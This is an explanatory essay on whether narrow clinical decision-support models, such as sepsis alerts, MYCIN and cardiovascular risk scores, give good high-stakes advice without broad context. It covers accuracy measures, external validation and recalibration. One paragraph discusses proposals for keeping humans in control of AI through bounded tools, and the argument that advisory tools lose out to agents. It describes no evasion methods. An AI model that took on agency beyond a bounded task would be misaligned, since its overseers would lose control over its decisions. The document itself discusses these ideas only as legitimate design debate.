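# Clinical Decision Support as a Test of Whether Narrow Models Can Give Good High-Stakes Advice

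## What clinical decision support is and how its accuracy is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, scores or warnings. Researchers built the first such programs in the 1970s, mostly as academic projects poorly connected to hospitals' other systems. Today's programs usually run inside the electronic health record, the hospital's digital file on each patient, which holds structured data (vital signs, laboratory results, orders) and free-text notes. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) divides the tools into those that apply IF-THEN rules written by experts and those that use a statistical or machine-learning model trained on past records.

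Clinical decision support takes several forms. When a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who already takes the blood thinner warfarin, a rule that pairs the two drugs triggers an on-screen warning about bleeding. Such drug-interaction alerts are among the most widespread kinds of decision support. A risk score combines several facts into one number. Before discharge, for example, software may estimate a patient's chance of being back in hospital within 30 days, and case managers use the list of high scorers to decide whom to help. An image classifier assigns a category or probability to a picture. It might flag a chest X-ray for possible pneumonia so that a radiologist reads it sooner. Alarms run continuously in the background. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes Sepsis Watch, which Duke University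 Hospital switched on in November 2018. The system recalculates sepsis risk every five minutes from 86 variables and shows high-risk patients to rapid-response nurses on a mobile dashboard.

### Sepsis

Most published accounts of prediction models in actual hospital use concern sepsis, which is organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) guidelines estimate that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Organ damage can advance quickly and treatment works best early, so hours matter, but false alarms lead to needless tests and antibiotics. Kathryn Pendleton, who directs a medical intensive care unit, told CHEST Physician that the 2026 guidelines had moved away from giving everyone antibiotics within the first hour, towards an approach based on the patient's risk.

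No clinical sign, laboratory value or scan uniquely identifies a septic patient, as the experts who wrote the current definition, Sepsis-3, conceded in a passage that *Sepsis Definitions* reproduces. Doctors infer sepsis from a pattern, and they can disagree about the same patient. The first consensus definition, from the 1990s, used temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. According to *Diagnostic Challenges in Sepsis*, patients in intensive care often meet those criteria whatever the reason for their admission, while some patients with severe infection and failing organs do not. Sepsis-3, which dates from 2016, requires a suspected or documented infection and an acute rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades the function of six organ systems, according to *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*.

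### From the record to the bedside

In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman had a bowel operation two days ago. At two in the morning a nurse enters a heart rate of 108, a temperature of 38.1°C and a breathing rate of 22. A blood test the previous evening showed a raised white cell count. These values are the model's input variables. If the nurse also writes in the free-text notes that the woman looks grey and is not making sense, a model that takes only structured data does not use that information.

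Developers built the model earlier, perhaps in another city, from the records of thousands of past patients, each labeled with the recorded outcome the model should learn to predict. No record shows for certain whether a patient had sepsis, so developers have to use a substitute. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and sorted their labels into two generations of consensus definition, diagnosis codes, definitions specific to one institution, and labels that were unclear. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

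The trained model outputs a score for the woman on the ward, say a 16% risk of sepsis in the next few hours. If the vendor or hospital has set the threshold at 10%, the software issues a warning. Amusa and colleagues stress how much depends on who receives the warning, when, through which interface and with what options for acting on it. It may be a pop-up that the nurse has to dismiss before she can continue working, or a line on a dashboard that nobody opens until the morning. A clinician may then examine the patient and order blood cultures and antibiotics, or judge that the fever is a normal result of surgery. She may also close the warning unread, which is more likely when most warnings are irrelevant. Clinicians call this decline in response alert fatigue.

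### Five measures on one table

Suppose a hospital runs such a model once on 1,000 ward patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. The figures below are invented, and each row covers the patients with the same predicted risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients | With sepsis | Without sepsis | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 16% | 74 | 6 | 68 | 8% |
| 1.6% | 386 | 3 | 383 | 0.8% |
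| 0.4% | 500 | 1 | 499 | 0.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 2% |

With the threshold at 10%, the model flags the 114 patients in the top two rows. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, is 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, is 882 of 980, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 16 of 114, or 14%. A nurse who checks every flagged patient will check about seven for each case of sepsis she finds. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is of little help here because a model that never flagged anyone would be right about 98% of them.

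A PPV of 14% looks odd beside a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The explanation lies in prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition in the first place:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are correct. It equals the proportion of all patients who receive a correct warning divided by the proportion who receive any warning. On a ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive predictive value of 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%, so about six in seven warnings are false. In an intensive care unit where 20% of patients have sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity give 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%.

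Real models show the same effect of prevalence on PPV. The Deterioration Index, a score from the American records company Epic Systems, flags hospital patients at risk of death or an unplanned move to intensive care. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, report that at one group of hospitals, with a cut-off of 41, it had a sensitivity of 50%, a specificity of 91% and a PPV of only 6%. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts death among neurological intensive-care patients. In an outside test, its sensitivity was 72.8% and its specificity was 73.9%, much worse than the Deterioration Index's, but its PPV was 30.3%. From these figures, the formula gives a death rate of about 13% among the neurological patients, whereas the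 event that the Deterioration Index predicts had a prevalence of about 1%.

Moving the threshold improves one measure at the expense of another. When the cut-off on the Deterioration Index rose from 41 to 54, PPV rose from 6% to 14%, so a smaller share of warnings were false. But sensitivity fell from 50% to 24%, so the score missed about three in four of the patients who deteriorated instead of half. How many false warnings to accept for each patient caught early is a judgement about patients and staff time that cannot be made from the data.

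AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in 16,289 pairs, and the scores tie in 2,356. Counting each tie as half gives 17,467 / 19,600, or 0.89.

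Most developers would be pleased with an AUROC of 0.89, but six in seven of this model's warnings are false. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it takes no account of prevalence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report a test of Sepsis Watch in four community emergency departments. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average PPV over all levels of sensitivity, was between 0.177 and 0.252.

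The last measure, calibration, is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Calibration is poor in the table. Only a quarter of the 40 patients with a predicted risk of 50% have sepsis, and the other predicted risks are also twice the observed rates. The predictions add up to 40 cases on a ward that has 20. This could happen if the developers trained the model where sepsis was twice as common. Halving every prediction would fix this without changing the order of the patients, so the AUROC would stay at 0.89. Adjusting predictions to local event rates in this way is called recalibration. If the threshold stayed at 10% afterward, the patients at 16% would drop to 8%, and six true cases would lose their warning. Singla and colleagues found that developers of sepsis models seldom reported calibration, and that those who did reported it inconsistently.

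### Why results fall in new places

Developers normally test a model on some of their own patients, whom they held back from training. This guards against a model that has memorised its training cases, but the held-back patients still come from the same wards, with the same laboratory and record-keeping. External validation is harder because it tests the model on patients from places or periods that the developers did not use to build it.

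In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) reviewed 572 studies, published up to December 2023, of machine-learning models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7%) included a test at a geographically separate hospital. In those, AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at the separate hospital, so the models ranked about four more pairs of patients in every hundred in the wrong order. Half of the models lost more than 0.05, and the worst lost 0.391.

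The average AUROC drop of 0.037 may understate the problem. Teams that plan an outside test may build sturdier models to begin with. Nearly 80% of the validated studies also used MIMIC, a public database of records from a single American hospital, so much of the evidence concerns models moved to or from that hospital. A small drop in AUROC can also accompany a large loss of usefulness. In a 2019 public competition on sepsis prediction, AUROC dropped only slightly at a hospital new to the models, but on a custom measure of usefulness based on warnings near the onset of sepsis, the models did worse there than making no predictions at all.

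Newer reviews suggest that the spread in accuracy matters more than the average. Lee and colleagues, some of whom work for the Korean medical-AI company AITRICS, pooled sepsis models and found an AUROC of 0.913, but they estimated that a comparable model in a new setting could score anywhere from 0.660 to 0.983. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 outside tests of Epic's tools. The Deterioration Index had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported, though single sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The Epic Sepsis Model scored 0.65, below the company's reported range of 0.76 to 0.83.

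Part of the explanation is overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of the original patients that do not recur elsewhere. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared simple and complex models across a European university hospital and MIMIC, and the simple ones transferred more reliably. Hospitals also differ in the patients they admit, the care they give and the way they document both. Patients are easier to rank by risk in a ward that mixes healthier patients with very sick ones than in a unit where everybody is very sick, so AUROC can change even when the model's errors on each kind of patient stay the same. AUROC rose by more than 0.05 at the new hospital for 5.5% of the models in Rockenschaub and colleagues' review, which they read as a sign that the two groups of patients were not comparable.

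### Missing context, and narrow and broad models

Some differences between hospitals never appear among a model's inputs. Institutional context means the facts about a hospital that bear on a decision, such as its patients, testing habits, record-keeping and workflow. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested a model that predicts whether a child in hospital will need intensive or routine care in the hours ahead. Its developers trained it on data from many institutions, and it performed excellently on other multi-hospital data but far worse at one hospital. The evaluators thought the likely reason was that where a child is placed depends on free intensive-care beds, nursing capacity, available physicians and local protocols. When they trained new models on that hospital's own records, using the same method and data elements, performance was excellent again. They had not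 added beds or staffing as inputs, but in their account the local outcomes already reflected them.

Patient context means facts about a patient that are relevant to the decision but are not among the model's inputs. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert that prompted doctors to vaccinate patients who had lost their spleen, which raises the risk of certain infections. The alert checked only one field, the problem list. Of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", 71% did not have it on that list, so the alert could not fire for them. The hospital addressed this with a second tool that helped staff complete the list. Other facts are not in any record, such as a wish to avoid intensive care that a patient has mentioned only to a night nurse.

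A narrow model performs a single prediction or classification task using a fixed set of inputs. Sepsis Watch takes 86 variables but is still narrow because it only predicts the risk of sepsis. A broad model is trained on many kinds of data and can perform many tasks. The main example is the large language model, which a doctor might ask to summarise a discharge letter, list possible causes of a fever and check a drug dose. Such a model could find the word "splenectomy" in an old surgical note if the hospital's software gives it the note. If it receives only the 86 variables, it has no more facts about the patient than Sepsis Watch does.

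## The argument that narrow medical advice fails for lack of context

The worry that a formula will miss a fact any sensible person would notice is older than medical software. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book that on the whole favoured formulas. Meehl compared clinical prediction, an expert's informal judgement, with statistical prediction, a rule that turns recorded facts into a forecast using the rates in past cases. He wanted to know which is more accurate about how a person will fare at college, on parole or after a severe mental illness.

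### Meehl and the broken leg

Suppose past records show that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put his chance of going near zero, but the records don't include injuries, so a prediction based on them alone is still 90%.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at spotting patients who are exceptions to a statistical table. But if a clinician claimed that a patient was different, Meehl would count how often such claims had turned out right, and ignore them if the clinician's record was worse than the table's.

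An invented example shows why the number of exceptions a clinician makes matters. Suppose that of 1,000 professors with Glotz's habits, ten have broken legs and stay at home, and 891 of the other 990 go to the cinema. The table predicts that everyone goes, and it is right 891 times. A clinician who changes the prediction only for the ten broken legs is right 901 times. But suppose she also predicts that fifty other professors will stay at home because they look tired, when tiredness in fact makes no difference. Of the fifty, 45 go anyway. She loses 45 correct predictions and gains five, which leaves her with 861, thirty fewer than the table.

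Recht also gives a general form of the argument. Let x stand for the recorded facts about a person, n_x for the number of people with those facts, N for the number of people in total, and q_x for the share of the n_x people who have the outcome. Let S(p, y) be the penalty for predicting p when the outcome y turns out to be 1 (it happened) or 0 (it did not). A rule that sees only x must give everyone with the same x the same prediction p_x, so the average penalty is

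average penalty = Σ_x (n_x / N) × [q_x S(p_x, 1) + (1 − q_x) S(p_x, 0)]

The best choice of p_x therefore depends only on the penalty and the rate q_x. If the penalty is the squared error (p − y)², the best prediction is q_x itself. An expert with the same facts can match this but can't beat it on average, however experienced she is. To beat it, she needs a fact not in x, such as the broken leg.

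Knowing which professors have broken legs reduces the average error only slightly. Among the 1,000 professors the overall rate is 89.1%, and predicting it for everybody gives an average squared error of 0.097. Predicting zero for the ten with broken legs and 90% for the rest lowers the error to 0.089. But for those ten, the prediction falls from 89.1% to zero. Recht makes the related point that an institution may care about the average, while the person affected by a decision cares about his own case.

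The proof has a second condition that matters for hospitals. Nobody knows q_x for future patients, so a real rule has to estimate it from past ones, and the estimate holds only while the new patients resemble the old. Using a sepsis model at a different hospital may break this condition even if no patient there has anything like a broken leg.

### How often experts beat the formula

Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria were. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better, according to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In one study that bears directly on the value of context, fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college students, using test scores, a personal questionnaire and an interview of 45 minutes to an hour with each student. The formula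 used only a college aptitude score and the student's high school rank, but its average error was smaller. Eleven counsellors did worse than the formula, and the other three did better, but not by a statistically significant margin.

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) later reviewed a much larger body of work, 136 studies that compared human judges with a mechanical rule, such as a regression equation or other fixed procedure. They converted the results to a common scale of accuracy. In Recht's summary, the rules were better by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of the comparisons, the two were close in 48%, and the judges were clearly better in fewer than 6%. Grove and colleagues put the average advantage of the rules at about 10%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), whom Recht also cites, reviewed 48 comparisons and found that 52% favoured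 statistics, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured clinicians.

These results are strong but limited in scope. Meehl confined his claim to predictions with a short list of possible outcomes, made from facts that somebody had already put into a form a rule could use. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. He also warned that he knew little about the skill of the clinicians in his studies, and that some of the equations had been tested on the same people they were fitted to, which makes an equation look more accurate than it is. The evidence undermines the belief that an expert with additional facts will usually make a better forecast than a simple rule without them. It leaves open whether a better rule with those facts would do better still, which is the question at issue with broad models.

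### MYCIN and the cholera patient

Thirty years after Meehl's book, the computer scientist John McCarthy made the complaint about missing knowledge against MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s. MYCIN advised doctors on antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood and for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. It used about 450 rules, written with the help of specialists, and about 1,000 further facts in tables, and it did not learn from patient records.

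MYCIN worked backward from its goal. To decide which bacteria the treatment should cover, it looked for rules whose conclusions concerned bacteria, checked which facts those rules required, and prompted the doctor for any that were missing. Each conclusion carried a numerical weight for the strength of the evidence. The program then recommended drugs against the most likely and most dangerous candidates from a fixed list of 120 organisms. If the doctor asked why a particular fact was needed, MYCIN displayed the rule that required it.

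*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) notes that MYCIN could hold information about such things as bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not about doctors, hospitals, illness or death. McCarthy reports that when a user told the program that a patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course was over.

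McCarthy attributed the mistake to MYCIN's failure to account for time and for events that happen together. Cholera kills because the damaged intestine loses fluid, and this loss continues while the antibiotic works. MYCIN's rules used facts about the patient to choose a treatment, but did not predict what would happen next. In another part of the lecture, *Common Sense Knowledge*, he noted that a doctor could not ask the program what would happen if she gave penicillin, or when the patient was likely to be well enough to go home.

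In this example, MYCIN lacked general medical knowledge about a disease outside the field its builders had designed it for, and it could not detect that the case was outside that field. The problem was not a missing fact about the hospital or the patient, since the user had entered the decisive fact about the patient. MYCIN also once accepted McCarthy's statement that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient. A programmer could have prevented either mistake by adding one rule. But McCarthy doubted that rules of this form could adequately represent common-sense facts, because each rule ties a fact to one specific procedure. By contrast, a person who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one or to explain one.

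He wrote that MYCIN still did reasonably well, provided that the user had common sense and understood its limits, and a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well. A draft abstract for *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983) states more generally that until programs have common sense, a person has to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation. On this account, a competent doctor can supply the knowledge the program lacks.

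### The blinded test

MYCIN did very well within its own field. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared it with doctors on ten cases of meningitis from a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. A physician who did not know how the program handled meningitis chose difficult and varied cases, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial disease. For each case, the team summarized the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and course in hospital before treatment. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each chose drugs based on the same summaries. The treatment the patient had actually received counted as a tenth prescription.

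Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten prescriptions for every case. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the raters did not know that a computer had written any of them. They called a prescription acceptable if it was equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative to it.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where a treatable organism was missed |
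|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, which suggests it was level with the specialists, not ahead of them. Even the experts were far from full agreement. In one case, most raters accepted MYCIN's choice of drugs for tuberculosis, but two rejected it.

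People close to the project ran the test on only ten patients, but for the question of context, a more important limit is that everyone worked from the same written summary. The test therefore measured what MYCIN could do once a person had decided which facts mattered and written them down. It did not test whether a doctor at the bedside would have noticed something else. The doctors who had treated the real patients may have acted on things the summary left out, and the raters could not credit them for it.

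### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The builders had meant to test MYCIN on hospital wards, but they never did, and they stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978. They gave their reasons in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their book on the project. Telephoning a specialist was easier than consulting MYCIN, which asked 50 or 60 questions each time, and more as the builders added knowledge. Doctors had to type the answers, including laboratory results that another computer in the same building already held, and they could not enter an important fact until the program asked for it.

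Money and equipment were also obstacles. MYCIN needed a kind of computer that hospitals and doctors' offices did not have, and the team did not want to rewrite it for smaller machines. Health agencies wanted a finished product, but the team thought the underlying methods still needed research. After the first three years, only the computer-science side of the work got funding. The doctors the team met every day worked at a teaching hospital and needed less help with antibiotics, or at least did not want it.

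MYCIN's limited coverage was also part of the problem. The builders conceded that a program for just meningitis and blood infections was not worth its cost to most doctors. When McCarthy asked experts why nobody was selling MYCIN, some said it would need constant updating, since it could not recognise the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which scientists had identified only after the program was finished. Others thought it unsafe because it could not detect cases beyond its limits. Narrowness therefore counted against MYCIN mainly because the program covered too few infections. Most of the other obstacles would have faced a program of any breadth that required a busy doctor to type 60 answers. The builders concluded that "acceptability is different from high performance".

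### The modern argument in three premises

Today's tools mostly learn from records instead of following hand-written rules, and many run automatically, so they ask no questions at all. The old complaint has survived the change. Put as an argument, it runs:

1. Narrow tools fail when hospitals use them.
2. They fail because they lack context.
3. Only broad models can supply that context.

If all three are true, good advice in high-stakes decisions requires a broad model, which would matter well beyond hospitals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, instead of a single general agent that pursues its own goals. Such proposals appeal to people who worry about losing control of AI, because humans keep making the decisions, with advice from the tools. The proposals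 are weaker if bounded tools give bad advice, since anybody who needed good advice would have a reason to build the general system. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems limited to advice would lose out to systems that act, partly because an agent can find the information it needs. However, Drexler allowed for systems with broad knowledge and a bounded task, so a language model that read a patient's notes and returned only a sepsis risk would fit his scheme. The scheme would be harder to defend if good advice required a system that also decides for itself what to do.

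The first premise treats several kinds of failure as one. A tool may rank patients badly, as the Epic Sepsis Model did in outside tests. It may rank them well but still give mostly false warnings because the condition is rare. Or it may be accurate but go unused, as happened with MYCIN. Poor workflow can leave even a sound model unused, for instance if its warnings go to someone who cannot act on them. Not all narrow tools rank patients badly. In outside tests, Epic's Deterioration Index ranked them about as well as the company had reported.

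Even where a model does rank patients badly, the second premise, which blames missing context, has at least two serious rival explanations. One is a wrong label. If developers train a sepsis model on billing codes, it learns which patients receive the code, and giving it more facts about each patient may only make it better at predicting billing. The other is an input that records what clinicians already suspect. Doctors order blood cultures when they think a patient may have an infection, so a model that uses the order as an input can look accurate on past records while telling the doctor little she did not already know. The remedy for the first problem is to change what the model predicts, and for the second, to change which facts it may use and from what time. A fair test of the premise would add the missing fact, keep the label, threshold and workflow the same, and check whether the advice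 improves.

On the third premise, context can come from sources other than broad models. Retraining on one hospital's own records fixed the model that predicted children's need for intensive care, and a second narrow tool fixed the vaccination alert that missed patients without a spleen. Clinicians can supply context too, although the counsellors in Meehl's study are a warning that people with more information do not always use it well. Experiments on clinicians who adjust a model's advice directly test whether they do.

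Broad models have their clearest advantage in the sort of knowledge that MYCIN lacked. Medical text used to train a large language model will describe the treatment of cholera many times, so nobody has to write a rule about fluids. The model still has to get facts about the individual patient from the notes or from what someone types in. A current shortage of intensive-care beds is in neither the textbooks nor the patient's file, so a broad model needs a connection to the bed-management system just as much as a narrow one does.

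## How risk scores turn a few variables into a probability

The easiest way to adapt a narrow model to a new hospital or country is to adjust its predictions with one or two numbers estimated there. This fixes some failures almost completely but doesn't fix others. The difference is clearest in a logistic score, the kind of model behind many risk calculators doctors use, because you can do the arithmetic by hand.

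### A score with three variables

The score below is invented. It uses a person's age, smoking and systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) to estimate their chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years.

total = −3.0 + 0.7 × (decades over 55) + 0.2 × (tens of mmHg over 120) + 0.7 if the person smokes

The intercept, −3.0, is the total for a 55-year-old non-smoker with a blood pressure of 120, and the other numbers are weights. For a 65-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 150, the total is −3.0 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.7 = −1.0.

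This total is a logit, or log-odds, which means the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the event. Turning the formula round gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

so the man's risk is 1 / (1 + e), or 27%. If he had never smoked, his total would be −1.7 and his risk 15%.

Logits keep every prediction between 0 and 1, however many risk factors a person has. With logits, a weight also multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor but changes their probabilities by different amounts. The weight of 0.7 for smoking doubles the odds, which raises the 65-year-old's risk from 15% to 27% but raises the risk of a 55-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 only from 5% to 9%.

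To fit the score to past records, software sets y = 1 for a person who had an event and y = 0 for a person who did not, and searches for the intercept and weights that maximise

Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

This sum is largest when people who had events get high predictions and the rest get low ones. Fitting the model this way makes the average predicted risk in the development data exactly equal to the event rate there. The intercept therefore includes the effect of anything that raised or lowered everyone's risk in that place and period, such as diet or the quality of care, even though these factors are not among the variables.

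### Moving the score to a healthier town

Suppose doctors use the score in a town where age, smoking and blood pressure matter just as much, but something else lowers everyone's log-odds by 1. The table covers 1,000 people there over ten years.

| Total | People | Predicted risk | Predicted events | Actual events | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 400 | 4.7% | 19 | 7 | 1.8% |
| −2 | 300 | 11.9% | 36 | 14 | 4.7% |
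| −1 | 200 | 26.9% | 54 | 24 | 12% |
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 27 | 27% |
| All | 1,000 | 15.9% | 159 | 72 | 7.2% |

The score still ranks people properly, but it predicts more than twice as many events as occur. Halving every prediction, which was enough in the sepsis example, would not work here, because the actual rate is 37% of the predicted one in the top row and 54% in the row with the highest risk. The correction has to happen on the logit scale:

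logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the original prediction and p′ is the corrected one. To find a and b, a statistician fits a new logistic model to local records with the original total as its only input. In this town a = −1 and b = 1, and the corrected risks are 1.8%, 4.7%, 11.9% and 26.9%, in line with the actual rates. If doctors offer a cholesterol-lowering statin to anyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, 600 people qualify under the original score and 300 under the corrected one. The 300 who no longer qualify have a true risk below 5%.

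The slope b matters when predictions are too spread out. In another invented town, a predicted risk of 4.7% is correct, but people with a predicted risk of 50% have an actual risk of only 18%. No single shift fits both groups, but setting a = −1.5 and b = 0.5 does. Like halving, any correction with a positive b leaves the AUROC unchanged, as *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* notes.

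A model can overestimate risk even where the condition is more common than in the patients it was developed on. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for narrowed heart arteries developed on patients of whom 31% had the condition. In Innsbruck 44% had it, yet the predictions were too high, so the patients there must have looked even riskier on the model's inputs than they were. The predictions were also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63, and researchers improved the calibration by re-estimating all the model's weights.

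### Cardiovascular scores in practice

Miscalibration changes how many people get treatment even when ranking is equally good. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of two British scores on two million patients, which the scores ranked about equally well (AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776). At the usual 20% threshold, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 qualified for treatment under the well-calibrated score, compared with 206 under the other, which overestimated risk.

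American doctors long used the pooled cohort equations, which tended to overestimate ten-year cardiovascular risk. *Combination of Cardiovascular, Kidney, and Metabolic Diseases in a Syndrome Named Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic* lists the reasons the American Heart Association wanted a replacement: less smoking, lower cholesterol, wider use of blood pressure drugs and the overestimation. A score that already includes smoking shouldn't become less accurate because fewer people smoke, but it would if treatment improved in ways its inputs don't record.

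The replacement, PREVENT, uses new weights estimated from 3.3 million people, adds kidney function and leaves out race. Its developers then tested the equations on another 3.3 million people from 21 further datasets, according to *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention*. Average follow-up in the development data was only 4.8 years, so the ten-year estimates depend heavily on the people followed for longer.

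Most of PREVENT's gain over the old equations was in calibration. According to a table from the 2026 US guideline, reproduced in Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), PREVENT ranks patients about as well as the old equations but estimates their risk much more accurately, and its estimates tend to be 40% to 50% lower. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, found that PREVENT improved both ranking and calibration in data representing 172.9 million Americans.

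PREVENT is now the recommended score in the United States. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) retired the 2018 cholesterol guideline, and Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, confirm that PREVENT's equations for heart attack and stroke replace the pooled cohort equations. The threshold at which doctors should begin to consider cholesterol-lowering drugs had to change too. It is now a ten-year risk of 3%, which epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) calls roughly equivalent to the former 7.5%. But cutting 7.5% by 40% to 50% gives 3.8% to 4.5%, so the guideline seems to have lowered the treatment threshold slightly more than the change of score required.

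Rates of heart disease differ greatly between European countries, which creates the same problem as the healthier town. For *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* (2021), researchers estimated weights for men and women from 677,684 people in 13 countries, then grouped European countries into four risk regions by death rates from cardiovascular disease and recalibrated the model for each region. A 50-year-old man who smokes and has a systolic pressure of 140, total cholesterol of 5.5 mmol/L and HDL, the protective kind, of 1.3 mmol/L has a ten-year risk of 5.9% in a low-risk country and 14.0% in a very high-risk one. The gap is 0.95 on the logit scale, almost the same as the shift in the invented town.

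SCORE2's correction has the same form as the equation above, with a slightly different transformation in place of the logit. It uses two numbers for each sex in each region, sixteen in all. The researchers estimated them from regional statistics covering 10.8 million people, according to Cambridge Network, without needing individual records. The European Society of Cardiology's 2021 prevention guideline uses SCORE2, and a 2026 review, *Bridging the evidence-to-practice gap in cardiometabolic prevention*, describes it as Europe's current score, to be used as part of a wider clinical evaluation.

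### What a few numbers can supply

The sixteen numbers summarise the combined effect of countries' diets, hospitals and tobacco taxes on how many people fall ill, without describing any of these factors. Nobody had to find out which mattered most. The numbers provide much of the institutional context a score needs for a decision that depends on a person's absolute risk.

It works only if each variable has a similar relative effect in the old and new places. Where the effects differ, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* advises that researchers may have to re-estimate individual weights, as some hospitals have done for sepsis models. A correction for a whole region may also fit a particular town or clinic poorly. Spanish doctors use both SCORE2, in its low-risk version, and REGICOR, a score adapted to Spain, and *Clinically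 Relevant Discordance Between SCORE2 and REGICOR in Spanish Workers* found that the two can put the same worker in different risk categories. Regional corrections don't add information about the individual patient, such as a parent who died of a heart attack at 45.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Recalibration cannot correct a weight with the wrong sign. In the mid-1990s an American project built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate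 below the average. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to send home might have sent home asthmatic patients who needed intensive care.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. It could have corrected that pattern, but it couldn't see which others might be dangerous, so it chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model also had a negative weight for asthma, but anyone could read and change it.

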